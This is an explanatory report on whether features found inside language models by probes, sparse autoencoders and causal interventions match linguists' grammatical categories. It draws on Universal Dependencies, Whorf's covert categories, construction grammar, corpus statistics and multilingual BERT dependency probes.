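# Language model features and linguists' grammatical categories

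## What model features and grammatical categories are

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context, most often to the next word of a text. The network represents the text as long lists of numbers, which researchers can now break down into thousands or even millions of components called features. Many features respond to grammar. For example, one is active on plural nouns, and another is active where a plural verb is expected. Linguists describe grammar using categories such as noun, subject, plural and relative clause. These grammatical categories are the classes of forms or relations needed to state a grammar's regularities, and linguists identified them independently of neural networks. How closely a model's features correspond to these categories is an open question. The features might match the categories, combine parts of several, or reflect regularities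 that nobody has described.

### Categories and how linguists mark them in text

The most familiar categories are the parts of speech, classes of words such as noun, verb and preposition whose members take similar endings and fit similar positions in a sentence. A dependency relation links two words, a head and a dependent. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked" as its subject. To label large amounts of text consistently, annotators follow an annotation scheme, a fixed list of labels with guidelines for applying them. The most used scheme across languages is Universal Dependencies (UD), a community project that began in 2014 and now covers nearly 200 languages. Version 2.18, released in May (Universal Dependencies, 2026), contains about 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words.

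The project's introductory example is the passive sentence "The dog was chased by the cat." Its annotation, slightly simplified, is shown below.

| Word | Part of speech | Some further properties | Head | Relation to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET (determiner) | definite article | dog | det |
| dog | NOUN | singular | chased | nsubj:pass (subject of a passive) |
| was | AUX (auxiliary) | past, singular | chased | aux:pass |
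| chased | VERB | past participle | none | root |
| by | ADP (preposition) | | cat | case |
| the | DET | definite article | cat | det |
| cat | NOUN | singular | chased | obl (oblique) |
| . | PUNCT | | chased | punct |

UD links content words directly, so "by" depends on "cat", though a linguist trained in another tradition might expect the reverse. UD does this because languages differ in their function words. Czech has no preposition here and puts "cat" in the instrumental case, but the link from "chased" to "cat" is the same as in English. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) lists 17 part-of-speech tags and 37 relations. Both lists are closed, though a language may add subtypes of relations, such as "pass" in the table.

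Some UD labels are not categories that a linguist would defend. Nivre and colleagues describe many of the relations for coordination, fixed expressions and punctuation as technical devices for fitting flat structures into a tree. The project also weighs linguistic adequacy against fast annotation, accurate computer parsing and ease of use for non-linguists, and it favours traditional grammatical terms for the sake of those users. When a feature fails to match a UD label, the label may therefore be a compromise between these goals.

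UD also omits much that linguists have described, including many constructions. A construction is a learned pairing of a grammatical form with a meaning or function, though linguists dispute the exact definition. The English passive is a construction, but the table has labels only for its parts (the passive subject, the passive auxiliary and the participle). Weissweiler, Böbel and colleagues (2024) point out in *UCxn* that UD marks the interrogative pronoun and its relation to the verb but has no label for "interrogative clause", and they propose an extra layer of annotation that would supply one. In a treebank without that layer, the interrogative clause is an unlabelled known category, because grammar books describe it but the annotation scheme doesn't record it.

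### Tokens, layers and activations

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces a phrase through Pythia-70m, a small open model made for research. The model first splits "The man I saw yesterday" into five tokens, the units it works with, and looks each one up in a vocabulary of 50,304. "The" is number 510 and "man" is number 637. Each number selects a list of 512 values, and six layers then add to these lists in turn. Within a layer, a component called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second component works on each token separately. The lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer are called activations, and the running total for a token is its residual stream. By the last layer, the residual stream at "yesterday" must contain the information that makes "is" a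 more likely continuation than "are", including that "man", three tokens back, is singular.

A token can be a whole word or part of one. Pythia's tokenizer keeps "uphold" as a single token but splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds", so the verb ending "-s", which a linguist would isolate, does not get its own token.

Individual positions in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. Solinsky and Pakhomov imagine a three-number system in which (1, 0, 0) stands for "noun". One could re-encode everything so that "noun" becomes (0.5, −3, 2), adjust the rest of the linear system to match, and it would behave exactly as before. So researchers look for directions instead of positions. In this report, a feature is a direction or group of units in the activations that responds to some property of the text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) rests on the hypotheses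 that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions, and that a network can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular.

### Probes, and why a good score proves little

The older way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe for parts of speech takes the activation h of a token and computes

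softmax(Ah + b)

where each row of the matrix A is a direction for one tag. The probe measures how far h points along each row, adds a constant from b, and converts the scores to probabilities. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained such a probe on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 English tags. It reached 97.2% accuracy.

This accuracy does not prove that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe can do well by memorising words. "The" is always a determiner, so a probe can tag it correctly just by recognising the word. Hewitt and Liang therefore built a control task in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag for all its occurrences, so that only memorisation could help. The linear probe still scored 71.2%, which was 26.0 points below its score on the real tags. They call this difference the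 probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, though nearly identical to the linear probe's. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read off the first.

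*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of control tasks because they make "love" a noun or a verb but never both. The best possible solution is therefore pure memorisation, which is not true of any real grammatical task. I take this as a limit on selectivity, which measures how easily a probe memorises. Words like "love" give more telling evidence, because the word alone doesn't determine its category.

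Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses the information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. For coarse parts of speech, where the probe had scored 92.3%, word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. For the beginnings of phrases, the probe had scored 85.1%, well above the 59.3% from guessing, yet deletion left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly higher than before. When the target word was masked, as in BERT's training, deletion lowered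 accuracy by less than one point.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last. They also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, though six properties are too few to be strong evidence. The phrase boundaries alone show that a probe can find a property in a layer where the model doesn't need it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports a reproduction with somewhat different figures but the same overall findings.

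### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to ask for. Dictionary learning starts without labels: it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Its commonest form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network whose units are known as latents. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns an activation x into latent values z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

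z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latent values, so training favours descriptions in which few latents are active. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Gao and colleagues prefer the TopK version, which keeps the k largest latent values, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone.

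In a toy example, activations have three numbers, the autoencoder has four latents and k is 2. The example omits the constants, and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The activation for the word "dogs" is (2, 1, 0.1).

| Latent | Direction | Value from the encoder | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
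| D | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.52 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.0 times A's direction to 1.0 times B's and gets (2, 1, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. If A turns out to be active on nouns in general and B on plurals, a researcher will name them "noun" and "plural", though the training did not use those names.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained one with about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

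The loss doesn't reward linguistic sense, and the pressure towards few active latents can work against it. In the toy case with the L1 penalty in place of TopK, describing "dogs" with A and B gives a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3. If plurals occur only on nouns, B can tilt towards the combined direction (2, 1, 0) and describe "dogs" by itself, at a value of about 2.24. This lowers the penalty, but the "noun" latent no longer activates on a plural noun. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption. The paper demonstrates it in a simulation with four known features, one of which occurs only alongside another, and proves that absorption lowers the loss in such a hierarchy. Grammar has many such hierarchies, so a latent with gaps in its coverage doesn't show that the model lacks the broader category.

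### Causal intervention

Whether the model uses a feature is something to test by changing it. In a causal intervention, researchers alter activations and observe how the output changes. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use pairs such as these:

- The author near the senators … (is)
- The authors near the senators … (are)

"The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" differ only in the number of the subject. To test a candidate direction for grammatical number, researchers can run the model on both and, at a chosen layer and token, replace the first's value along that direction with the second's, leaving everything else unchanged. If the direction carries number, the model should now continue "The author near the senators" with "are".

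Arora and colleagues measure the effect as a log odds-ratio. If "is" was ten times as likely as "are" before the change, and "are" is four times as likely as "is" after it, the score is ln(10 × 4), or about 3.7. A score of zero means no effect. On a Pythia model with a billion parameters, directions from linear probes averaged 3.66 over 29 tasks, and random directions averaged 0.03. A method that searches for the direction that changes the output most scored 10.74, but it could also force the model into arbitrary, meaningless pairings. After a correction for this, based on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, that method scored 3.34, below the probe's 4.24.

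Interventions need controls too, and a successful one can still mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which an edit changed the answer through a route the model had not been using before. The opposite error is also possible. If a model has two routes to the same result, removing a feature it uses may not change that result.

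### What a comparison can show

Grammar is a good place to test these methods because its labels already existed. Templeton and colleagues interpreted a latent as "Golden Gate Bridge" after reading texts that activated it, then had another model rate how well such texts fitted the description. A description written this way will tend to fit the feature. UD's labels follow guidelines written without reference to any model's activations, and Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, chose parts of speech partly for that reason. They add that the classes differ usefully among themselves, since new nouns appear often and new determiners rarely. Independent labels are still not neutral, and Gao and colleagues warn that checking a dictionary for expected features relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

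Two figures do most of the work in a comparison. Precision is the share of a feature's active tokens that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's tokens on which the feature is active. The possible outcomes are these:

- The feature matches the category, with both figures high.
- It splits the category, with high precision and low recall. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent that seems to respond to plural nouns for humans, such as "children", and not to plural nouns in general.
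- It merges categories, with high recall and low precision. A latent active on both "the" and "my" would merge UD's determiners with some of its pronouns.
- It matches an unlabelled known category, such as the interrogative clause.
- It tracks a surface property, such as the identity of a word or its position in the sentence.
- It matches nothing that anyone has described.

These cases are not always easy to tell apart. Many grammars put "the" and "my" in one class, so a feature that seems to merge categories under UD's labels may match a single category in another grammar. A latent active only on "of" has perfect precision and low recall for prepositions, as would a latent for a real subclass of prepositions. Substituting words can help distinguish a feature for a word from a grammatical one. Lamsiyah and colleagues hold that a grammatical feature should still track its contrast when the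 words change, whereas a feature for a word need not.

The last outcome is the most interesting and the easiest to misinterpret. Absorption can produce an odd class, and so can chance in training, since two dictionaries for the same model may disagree. Failing to find a feature is just as hard to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the cause may be the layer chosen, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data or the encoder, none of which would mean that the model lacks the category.

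## How linguists decide that a category exists

Linguists have long had to find categories in unlabeled data. A fieldworker with recordings of an undescribed language has no list of its word classes and must work them out from how the words behave. In *Grammatical Categories*, Whorf (1945) warned against starting from what a word "does", because people's ideas about that vary with their native language and education. He wanted categories to be based on which forms occur together and which never do, since such facts "are the same for all observers".

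### Tests for word classes

Linguists gather evidence for a category with distributional tests, which check where a word can occur. In a substitution test, a linguist replaces one word with another and asks speakers whether the sentence is still acceptable. "Luck" can replace "money" in "we had some money", but "happy" can't. A co-occurrence test checks which words can appear beside a word. Most adjectives, unlike nouns, combine with "very". An inflection test checks which endings a word can take, such as the "-er" of "happier". The lecture slides *Pushing the boundaries of word classes* rank syntactic tests, alone or combined with evidence from word endings, above meaning. For example, "lightning" passes the tests for a noun, although it is more like an event than a thing.

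The tests usually agree, but for "fun" they don't.

| Test | luck | happy | fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We had some ___" | yes | no | yes |
| "The ___ we had" | yes | no | yes |
| "It seems ___" | no | yes | yes |
| "A very ___ evening" | no | yes | for some speakers |
| Comparative in "-er" | no | yes | for some speakers |

"Fun" is a noun in "some fun" and an adjective in "a very fun evening", so one could say that English now has two words, much as it has a noun and a verb "love". But in "that was fun", nothing shows which one is present, and a speaker may never need to decide. Denison (2013) discusses recent changes in everyday English that blur the lines between nouns, adjectives and pronouns, and asks how useful the traditional classes still are. A UD annotator must still give "fun" one tag each time it occurs. If a feature is active on only some uses of "fun", its mismatch with the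 tags may come from English itself.

### Gradience, and who chooses the tests

Bas Aarts, a linguist at University College London, calls such cases gradience and distinguishes two types. In subsective gradience, members of one class show its properties to different degrees. "Happy" is a more typical adjective than "utter", because you can say "an utter fool" but not "the fool is utter" or "a very utter fool", while "happy" works in all three positions. In intersective gradience, a word has properties of two classes, as "fun" does of nouns and adjectives.

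Aarts nevertheless keeps the classes distinct. A 2008 Times Higher Education review of his book *Syntactic Gradience* describes his method as applying distributional criteria and "weighing up the evidence" when they conflict. Under this method, a word with more noun properties than adjective properties is a noun, even if it is an atypical one.

The result depends on which properties are in the table. For a speaker who rejects "very fun" and "funner", "fun" has two noun properties and one adjective property. For a speaker who accepts both, it has two noun properties and three adjective properties. If the table also includes "no ___ at all" and "our ___ was over", the second speaker's count becomes four noun properties to three adjective properties, although the new tests mostly repeat the first two noun tests. Smith, in *Multiple property models of lexical categories*, argues that models that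 count properties this way, including Aarts's, run into problems in four areas.

In *Radical Construction Grammar* (2001), William Croft objects to the whole procedure, calling it methodological opportunism because linguists rely on the tests that produce the classes they expected and explain away the others. He sees no principled way to choose which tests define a noun. His alternative is to let every construction define its own category. The words that fit after "very" form one category, the words that fit after "some" form another, and the two can overlap to any extent. Each category can have a sharp boundary wherever speakers' judgements are sharp, but together they don't divide the vocabulary into parts of speech. Croft explains the traditional classes by patterns that recur across languages and limit how much distributions can vary.

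This disagreement affects how to interpret a model's features. Suppose a latent is active on exactly the words that can follow "very". Croft would count those words as a complete category of English, and the only mistake would be to call it "adjective" and expect it to predict anything about other constructions. Aarts would treat the ability to follow "very" as one property of adjectives and adverbs, and would consider a new class based on it alone a false discovery if the other tests did not pick out the same words.

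### The prefix un- and Whorf's covert categories

Some grammatical categories are marked so rarely that they are easy to miss. Whorf called a category overt if it is marked in nearly every sentence where it occurs, like the English plural. A covert category, or cryptotype, is marked only in certain types of sentence, and he called this distinctive behaviour the category's reactance. English names of cities and countries form a covert category. A speaker can say "I live in Boston", but not "That's Boston, I live in it", because English requires "there" in place of "in it".

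Whorf showed that such classes belong to grammar and are not just knowledge about the world. His example was a pair of goldfish called Jane and Dick. "Each goldfish likes its food" is normal English, but "Jane likes its food" isn't, because the pronoun has to match the name even if the speaker doesn't know the sex of the fish.

Whorf's best-known cryptotype comes from another essay, *A Linguistic Consideration of Thinking in Primitive Communities*, drafted around 1936 but not published until 1956. English speakers say "uncover", "uncoil", "undress", "unfasten", "unlock" and "untie", but not, according to Whorf, "unbreak", "undry", "unheat" or "unlift". He noticed that the verbs that take "un-" involve covering, enclosing or attaching one surface to another. English has no word for that set of meanings, which Whorf called "subtle, intangible". *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the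 Retreat from Overgeneralization* (Blything, Ambridge and Lieven, 2014) quotes the passage.

One can find something in common among almost any dozen verbs, so two lists of verbs and a guess about their meaning would be weak evidence. Whorf therefore added predictions about new verbs. He argued that if a made-up verb "flimmick" meant to tie a tin can to something, people would happily say "he unflimmicked the dog", but if it meant to take apart, nobody would use "unflimmick" to mean put together. He also thought that someone who knew the cryptotype could have predicted, when "camouflage" and "wangle" entered English, that only "camouflage" would take the prefix "un-".

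The un- class is still weaker than some of Whorf's others in that its only reactance is the prefix. Intransitive verbs such as "arrive" and "gleam" have several reactances that coincide, as they have no passive or causative ("I had it cooked") and take no noun after them. The case for the un- class therefore depends on whether the meaning Whorf proposed predicts which verbs take the prefix.

In *Cryptotype, Overgeneralization and Competition*, Li and MacWhinney trained a small neural network on 160 English verbs to choose a reversing prefix. It developed structured internal representations of the cryptotype and made errors that children also make, such as "unbury". Their *In Search of the Hidden Meaning* adds that the network couldn't learn the correct choices from the sounds of the verbs alone. This is an early case of researchers finding a covert category inside a network, but they had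 given the network semantic properties for each verb, drawn mainly from Whorf's account. The simulations show that a network can learn the category from those properties, but not that a learner without them would arrive at the same class.

In *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, Ambridge (2012) asked eighteen children aged 5–6, eighteen aged 9–10 and eighteen adults to rate un- forms of 48 verbs, in sentences such as "Bart unclosed the box", on a five-point scale of faces. Of these forms, 31 occur in the 100-million-word British National Corpus and 17 don't. Li and MacWhinney had earlier asked fifteen people which of 20 semantic properties applied to each verb, and Ambridge condensed their answers into one score. He then tested whether this score predicted the ratings after allowing for the frequency of the un- form and of the plain verb, how reversible the action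 seemed, and how common the alternatives were ("release" for "unsqueeze", for example). The table gives the effect of the semantic score, where a positive number means that verbs with higher scores got better ratings.

| Verbs | Age 5–6 | Age 9–10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 0.20 (p = 0.03) | 0.49 (p < 0.01) | 0.29 (p = 0.01) |
| The 31 with un- forms in the corpus | 0.17 (p = 0.10) | 0.52 (p < 0.01) | 0.39 (p = 0.01) |
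| The 17 without | 0.18 (p = 0.44) | 0.53 (p < 0.01) | −0.09 (p = 0.54) |

Ambridge takes this as support for the cryptotype at every age, and the first row does support some semantic class. It is less clear that the class is Whorf's. The properties that contribute most to the score are change of location (0.92) and the separability of the two things involved (0.91). The properties closest to covering and enclosing, "A surrounds B", "A obscures B" and "A contains B", all fall below 0.5, Ambridge's threshold for a large contribution. The bottom right cell also fits the cryptotype poorly, because a speaker who used it to judge new forms should rate some of the missing ones higher than others. But there are only 17 such verbs, and adults mostly gave the lowest rating to forms they had never heard, which leaves little variation for any predictor to explain.

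Blything and colleagues used the same verbs with younger children, and asked them to complete sentences as well as judge them. The frequency of alternatives like "release" predicted which un- forms the children produced at ages 3–4 and 5–6. The cryptotype score predicted the older group's judgements.

In *Lexical semantics vs. lexical pragmatics*, Horn thinks Whorf drew the boundary in the wrong place. Many of the supposedly impossible verbs are in use. Lawyers talk of trying to "unring the bell", software has an "undelete" command, and "Un-break my heart" is a song lyric. Horn argues that all of them meet a single requirement, which is that the un- verb describes a change of state that reaches an endpoint. To "unlove" someone, for example, is to stop loving them. Other restrictions come from the world. People rarely need a verb for an event that can't happen, but they readily coin one when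 science fiction or new technology makes the event imaginable.

Horn's examples refute the strict version of Whorf's list. They are less of a problem for a graded version, in which "unring" is possible but striking because it lies outside the usual meanings. Ambridge's results with adults are also a problem for Horn. If the remaining restrictions are about what can happen in the world, how reversible an action seemed should have affected the adults' ratings, but it did not predict them (−0.08, p = 0.55). Whorf did find a real regularity that no grammar had named. After eighty years of work on it, the evidence that the class exists is stronger than the evidence for any account of what its members share.

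### When a pattern counts as a construction

Construction grammar is a family of theories that describe grammatical knowledge as a stock of constructions. Adele Goldberg gave the standard rule for identifying a construction in *Constructions* (1995). A pairing of form and meaning is a construction if some aspect of its form or meaning doesn't follow from its parts or from constructions already established.

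The sentence "She baked him a cake" implies that she meant him to have it. Baking itself does not involve a recipient, so Goldberg attributes that meaning to the pattern of a verb with two objects. A critic could instead attribute it to a second sense of "bake", "make by baking for someone". Goldberg answers that this approach requires implausible verb senses. To explain "He sneezed the napkin off the table", "sneeze" would need a sense meaning "move something by sneezing", which nobody would propose for any other reason.

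Under this rule, a proposed construction is a false discovery if someone can derive it from patterns already on the list. Two linguists who start from different lists can therefore disagree about the same pattern without either making an error.

In *Constructions at Work* (2006), Goldberg also counted fully predictable patterns as constructions, arguing that speakers store them if they hear them often enough. "I don't know" follows from ordinary rules of English, but people probably remember it whole. The change brought the definition closer to what psychologists know about memory, but it made false discoveries harder to recognise because Goldberg set no threshold for "often enough". "Of the" is one of the most frequent word pairs in English, but few linguists would want it in a grammar as a unit with its own function. Corpus counts alone can't exclude it, so linguists would also need evidence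 about what speakers store, or at least a function for the pair as a whole.

*Can Construction Grammar Be Proven Wrong?* (Cappelle 2024) asks whether the claim that a construction exists is always falsifiable. Its test case is the general pattern behind "look the number up" and "look up the number". Speakers clearly know many individual combinations of verb and particle. Cappelle concludes that experiments have not been able to show whether speakers also store an abstract pattern that covers them, though he thinks linguistic reasoning can still justify the pattern.

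He also proposes a test for the whole theory, which holds that every piece of grammatical knowledge pairs a form with a meaning. Evidence that speakers know some patterns purely as forms would refute it. The usual candidate is putting the auxiliary verb before the subject, which English does in questions ("has she left?"), in conditions ("had she left, ...") and after negative words ("never had she left so early"). It's hard to see a single meaning that all these uses share.

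Construction grammarians had answered a version of this challenge in advance. Goldberg argued in 2006 that inversion has a common function, which is to mark sentences that differ from an ordinary positive statement. Robert Borsley and Frederick Newmeyer replied in 2009 that this function is too loose to predict where inversion occurs. Charles Fillmore, a founder of the theory, accepted that some constructions have no meaning. On his view, Cappelle's test could succeed and refute only the stricter versions of construction grammar. The result would also fit Whorf's view, since he allowed for purely formal classes, such as the "strong" and "weak" verbs of English ("sing, sang" and "walk, walked").

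### Words that prefer a construction

Corpus linguists try to replace judgement with counting. Anatol Stefanowitsch and Stefan Gries introduced collostructional analysis in *Collostructions* (2003) to measure how strongly a word is attracted to a slot in a construction. One of their examples is the pattern "N waiting to happen", where N is a noun. They searched the British National Corpus and filled in a table like this for each noun:

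| | "N waiting to happen" | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "accident" | 14 | 8,606 | 8,620 |
| Other words | 21 | 10,197,659 | 10,197,680 |
| Total | 35 | 10,206,265 | 10,206,300 |

If "accident" had no special connection with the pattern, the expected number in the first cell would be the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total:

8,620 × 35 / 10,206,300 ≈ 0.03

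The actual count is 14. Under Fisher's exact test, the probability of a count at least that high by chance is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. The analyst repeats the calculation for every noun in the slot, ranks the nouns by the results, and looks for a meaning shared by those at the top. Here the top two are "accident" and "disaster", which suggests that the slot is for bad events.

The grand total is the least reliable number in the table. It should be the number of constructions in the corpus where "accident" might have appeared, but nobody knows how to count those, so Stefanowitsch and Gries used the number of verbs instead. Joan Bybee criticised this step in *Language, Usage and Cognition* (2010). For "accident" it makes little difference, because dividing the total by ten still gives a probability of around 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

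The problem is more serious for rare words. With only 35 examples of the pattern, any word that occurs fewer than about 15,000 times in the corpus, as most English nouns do, reaches p < 0.05 by appearing in the slot once. "Earthquake", "invasion" and "recovery" each appeared once, so their statistical significance is hardly evidence of anything, and "recovery" isn't a bad event. "Accident" and "disaster" account for 26 of the 35 examples. The finding is therefore equally consistent with a class of nouns for bad events and with two set phrases plus a few playful imitations.

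Adam Kilgarriff argued in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (2005) that speakers don't choose words at random, so with enough text the association between almost any two linguistic items will differ from chance. Likewise, when a researcher compares thousands of latents with dozens of grammatical labels over millions of tokens, nearly every comparison will be statistically significant, so the size of an association matters much more than its p-value.

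### Dimensions first, names afterwards

In collostructional analysis the researcher at least picks the construction. Douglas Biber's *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988) started with a list of 67 grammatical and lexical features and let a statistical procedure group them. He counted each feature in 481 spoken and written English texts, and applied factor analysis, which looks for sets of counts that rise and fall together. It models the standardised count of feature i in a text as

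xᵢ = λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the text's scores on a few hidden factors, each λ (a "loading") gives the strength of the link between a feature and a factor, and eᵢ is whatever remains. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, factor analysis uses only a handful of factors and lets all of them contribute to every text.

On the first factor, verbs of thinking and feeling had a loading of 0.96, contractions 0.90 and second-person pronouns 0.86, while nouns had −0.80 and prepositions −0.54. Biber looked for what the features had in common only after he had these loadings. He decided that the positive ones suit speakers who are interacting in real time and that the negative ones pack information densely, so he named the dimension "involved versus informational production". When he then scored each type of text, face-to-face conversations averaged 35.3 and official documents −18.1,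 as one would expect from the name.

That check is useful but not very severe, because the factor came from the same texts. Factor analysis also extracts factors from any correlated data, even when the correlations are trivial. For example, texts with many pronouns have fewer nouns partly because pronouns replace nouns. The analyst must also choose how many factors to keep and how to rotate them, and different rotations fit the correlations equally well but suggest different names for the factors. A better test is to repeat the analysis on new material. In *Dimensions of Register Variation* (1995), Biber compared English with Somali, Korean and Nukulaelae Tuvaluan, a Polynesian language, and found a contrast between conversational and informational styles in each, though the grammatical features behind it differed.

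Even a dimension that passes this test describes texts rather than positions in a sentence. A model feature that tracked Biber's first dimension might be active on contractions, "you" and "think", and a linguist who listed those tokens could easily mistake them for a strange new word class. The linguist can check by holding the style of the text constant and seeing whether the feature still groups those tokens together.

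### Word classes without a grammarian

The closest ancestor of the search for grammar in model features is the unsupervised induction of word classes, in which a program sorts a vocabulary into groups using nothing except raw text. Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM described a lasting method in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (1992). Each word begins in a class of its own. The program then merges two classes at a time, and always picks the merger that costs least in

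I = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a word of class a comes directly before a word of class b, and the sum runs over all pairs of classes. I is high when knowing the class of one word helps to predict the class of the next. Merging "Monday" and "Tuesday" barely lowers I because they have nearly the same neighbours, while merging "Monday" with "the" would lower it a lot. In effect, the program runs a substitution test on every pair of words at once, using frequencies instead of a speaker's judgement.

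Judging the word classes a program produces is harder than producing them. The most common score gives each class the tag that most of its tokens have in a hand-labelled text, and then measures accuracy. This favours programs that make more classes. If every word has its own class, the score is the same as for tagging each word with its most frequent tag, which is above 90% for English, though the program has discovered nothing. Hewitt and Liang later met the same problem with probes that memorise words. A fairer score measures both whether each class contains only one tag and whether each tag stays in one class. Christos Christodoulopoulos, Sharon Goldwater and Mark Steedman compared seven systems in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS Induction* (2010), and found that some of the oldest and simplest performed surprisingly well compared with newer ones.

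All such scores assume that the tags are right, but tagsets can leave out real categories. One of the classes that Brown and colleagues printed contains the days of the week. No common tagset has a label for these words, so separating them from other nouns lowers the second half of the score. But they do behave alike. English speakers say "on Friday" with no article and "see you Friday" with no preposition, but not "see you office". Whorf would have called these patterns reactances, and the days of the week are a small but real covert category of English.

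Another of the printed classes consists of "that", "tha" and "theat". It's just as consistent by the program's measure, since a misspelt word appears next to the same words as the correct one, but a grammar of English doesn't need to mention it. The program forms this class as easily as it forms the days of the week, and only someone who knows the words can tell that this one comes from typing errors rather than from a distinction in English.

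## Dependency relations in multilingual BERT

A noun can be a subject in one sentence and an object in another, so word classes cover only part of a grammar. Two papers compared the relations in UD with the internal workings of BERT. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, mapped relations in 11 languages using multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on text in 104 languages. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, looked for relations in the components that copy information between words. mBERT has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but both papers are still useful because they list specific places where the relations found in the model differ from those in UD.

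### The structural probe

Chi and colleagues used the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. The probe predicts the number of links between two words in the dependency tree, rather than a label. In "The dog was chased by the cat", "chased" and "cat" are one link apart, although two words stand between them. "Chased" and "by" are adjacent but two links apart, because UD attaches "by" to "cat".

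The probe consists of a single matrix B. It multiplies the activations h of two words by B and takes the squared distance between the results:

d(i, j) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖²

Training adjusts B so that, over all pairs of words in a set of annotated sentences, these values come as close as possible to the number of links between them. To get a tree for a new sentence, researchers connect its words so that the total distance is smallest, then calculate the percentage of annotated links the tree recovers. mBERT averaged 76.8% over the 11 languages. A copy of the network with random values in its layers reached 52.9%, and linking each word to the next one gave 47.9%.

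Because the probe uses squared distance, all links in a sentence have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another in a perfect solution. For example, the step from "dog" to "chased" and the step from "chased" to "cat" each have length 1. "Dog" and "cat" are two links apart, so their squared distance should be 2, and by Pythagoras' theorem this requires the two steps to be perpendicular. Since all links have the same length, any difference between a subject and a determiner must lie in the direction of the link. The training uses no relation labels, so it doesn't specify a direction for each relation.

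### A map of 100,000 relations

To examine these directions, Chi and colleagues trained one probe on all 11 languages and computed a vector for each link:

v = B(h_head − h_dependent)

For "the dog", the vector is the transformed activation of "dog" minus that of "the". They took 100,000 such vectors, each with 32 numbers, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. They coloured each point by its UD label, using the 11 most common relations apart from punctuation.

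The colours mostly formed separate patches, and links with the same label tended to share a patch across languages. In a test with English and French, many of the random network's patches contained a single word, such as "for" or "pour", and the two languages hardly overlapped. The shared patches therefore depend on what mBERT learned in training. They also depend on UD, because its annotators decided which words to link and which word in each pair was the head, although the patches were formed without the names of the relations.

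The table sorts the main patterns that Chi and colleagues describe into the possible outcomes of a comparison.

| Pattern on the map | UD relation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects are apart from objects | nsubj, obj | Match |
| Expletives ("It is cold") are apart from other subjects | expl | Match |
| Direct and indirect objects are together | obj, iobj | Merger |
| Adjectives before the noun are apart from those after it | amod | Split by a surface property |
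| Adjuncts ("on Tuesday") are with subjects near the start of a sentence and with objects elsewhere | obl | Surface property |
| Definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives form four groups | det | Unlabelled known categories |
| Definite articles that begin a sentence are apart from the rest | det | Surface property |
| Relative pronouns are with some subordinators | nsubj, mark | Merger, possibly a known category |
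| Negative adverbs are apart from other adverbs | advmod | Unlabelled known category |

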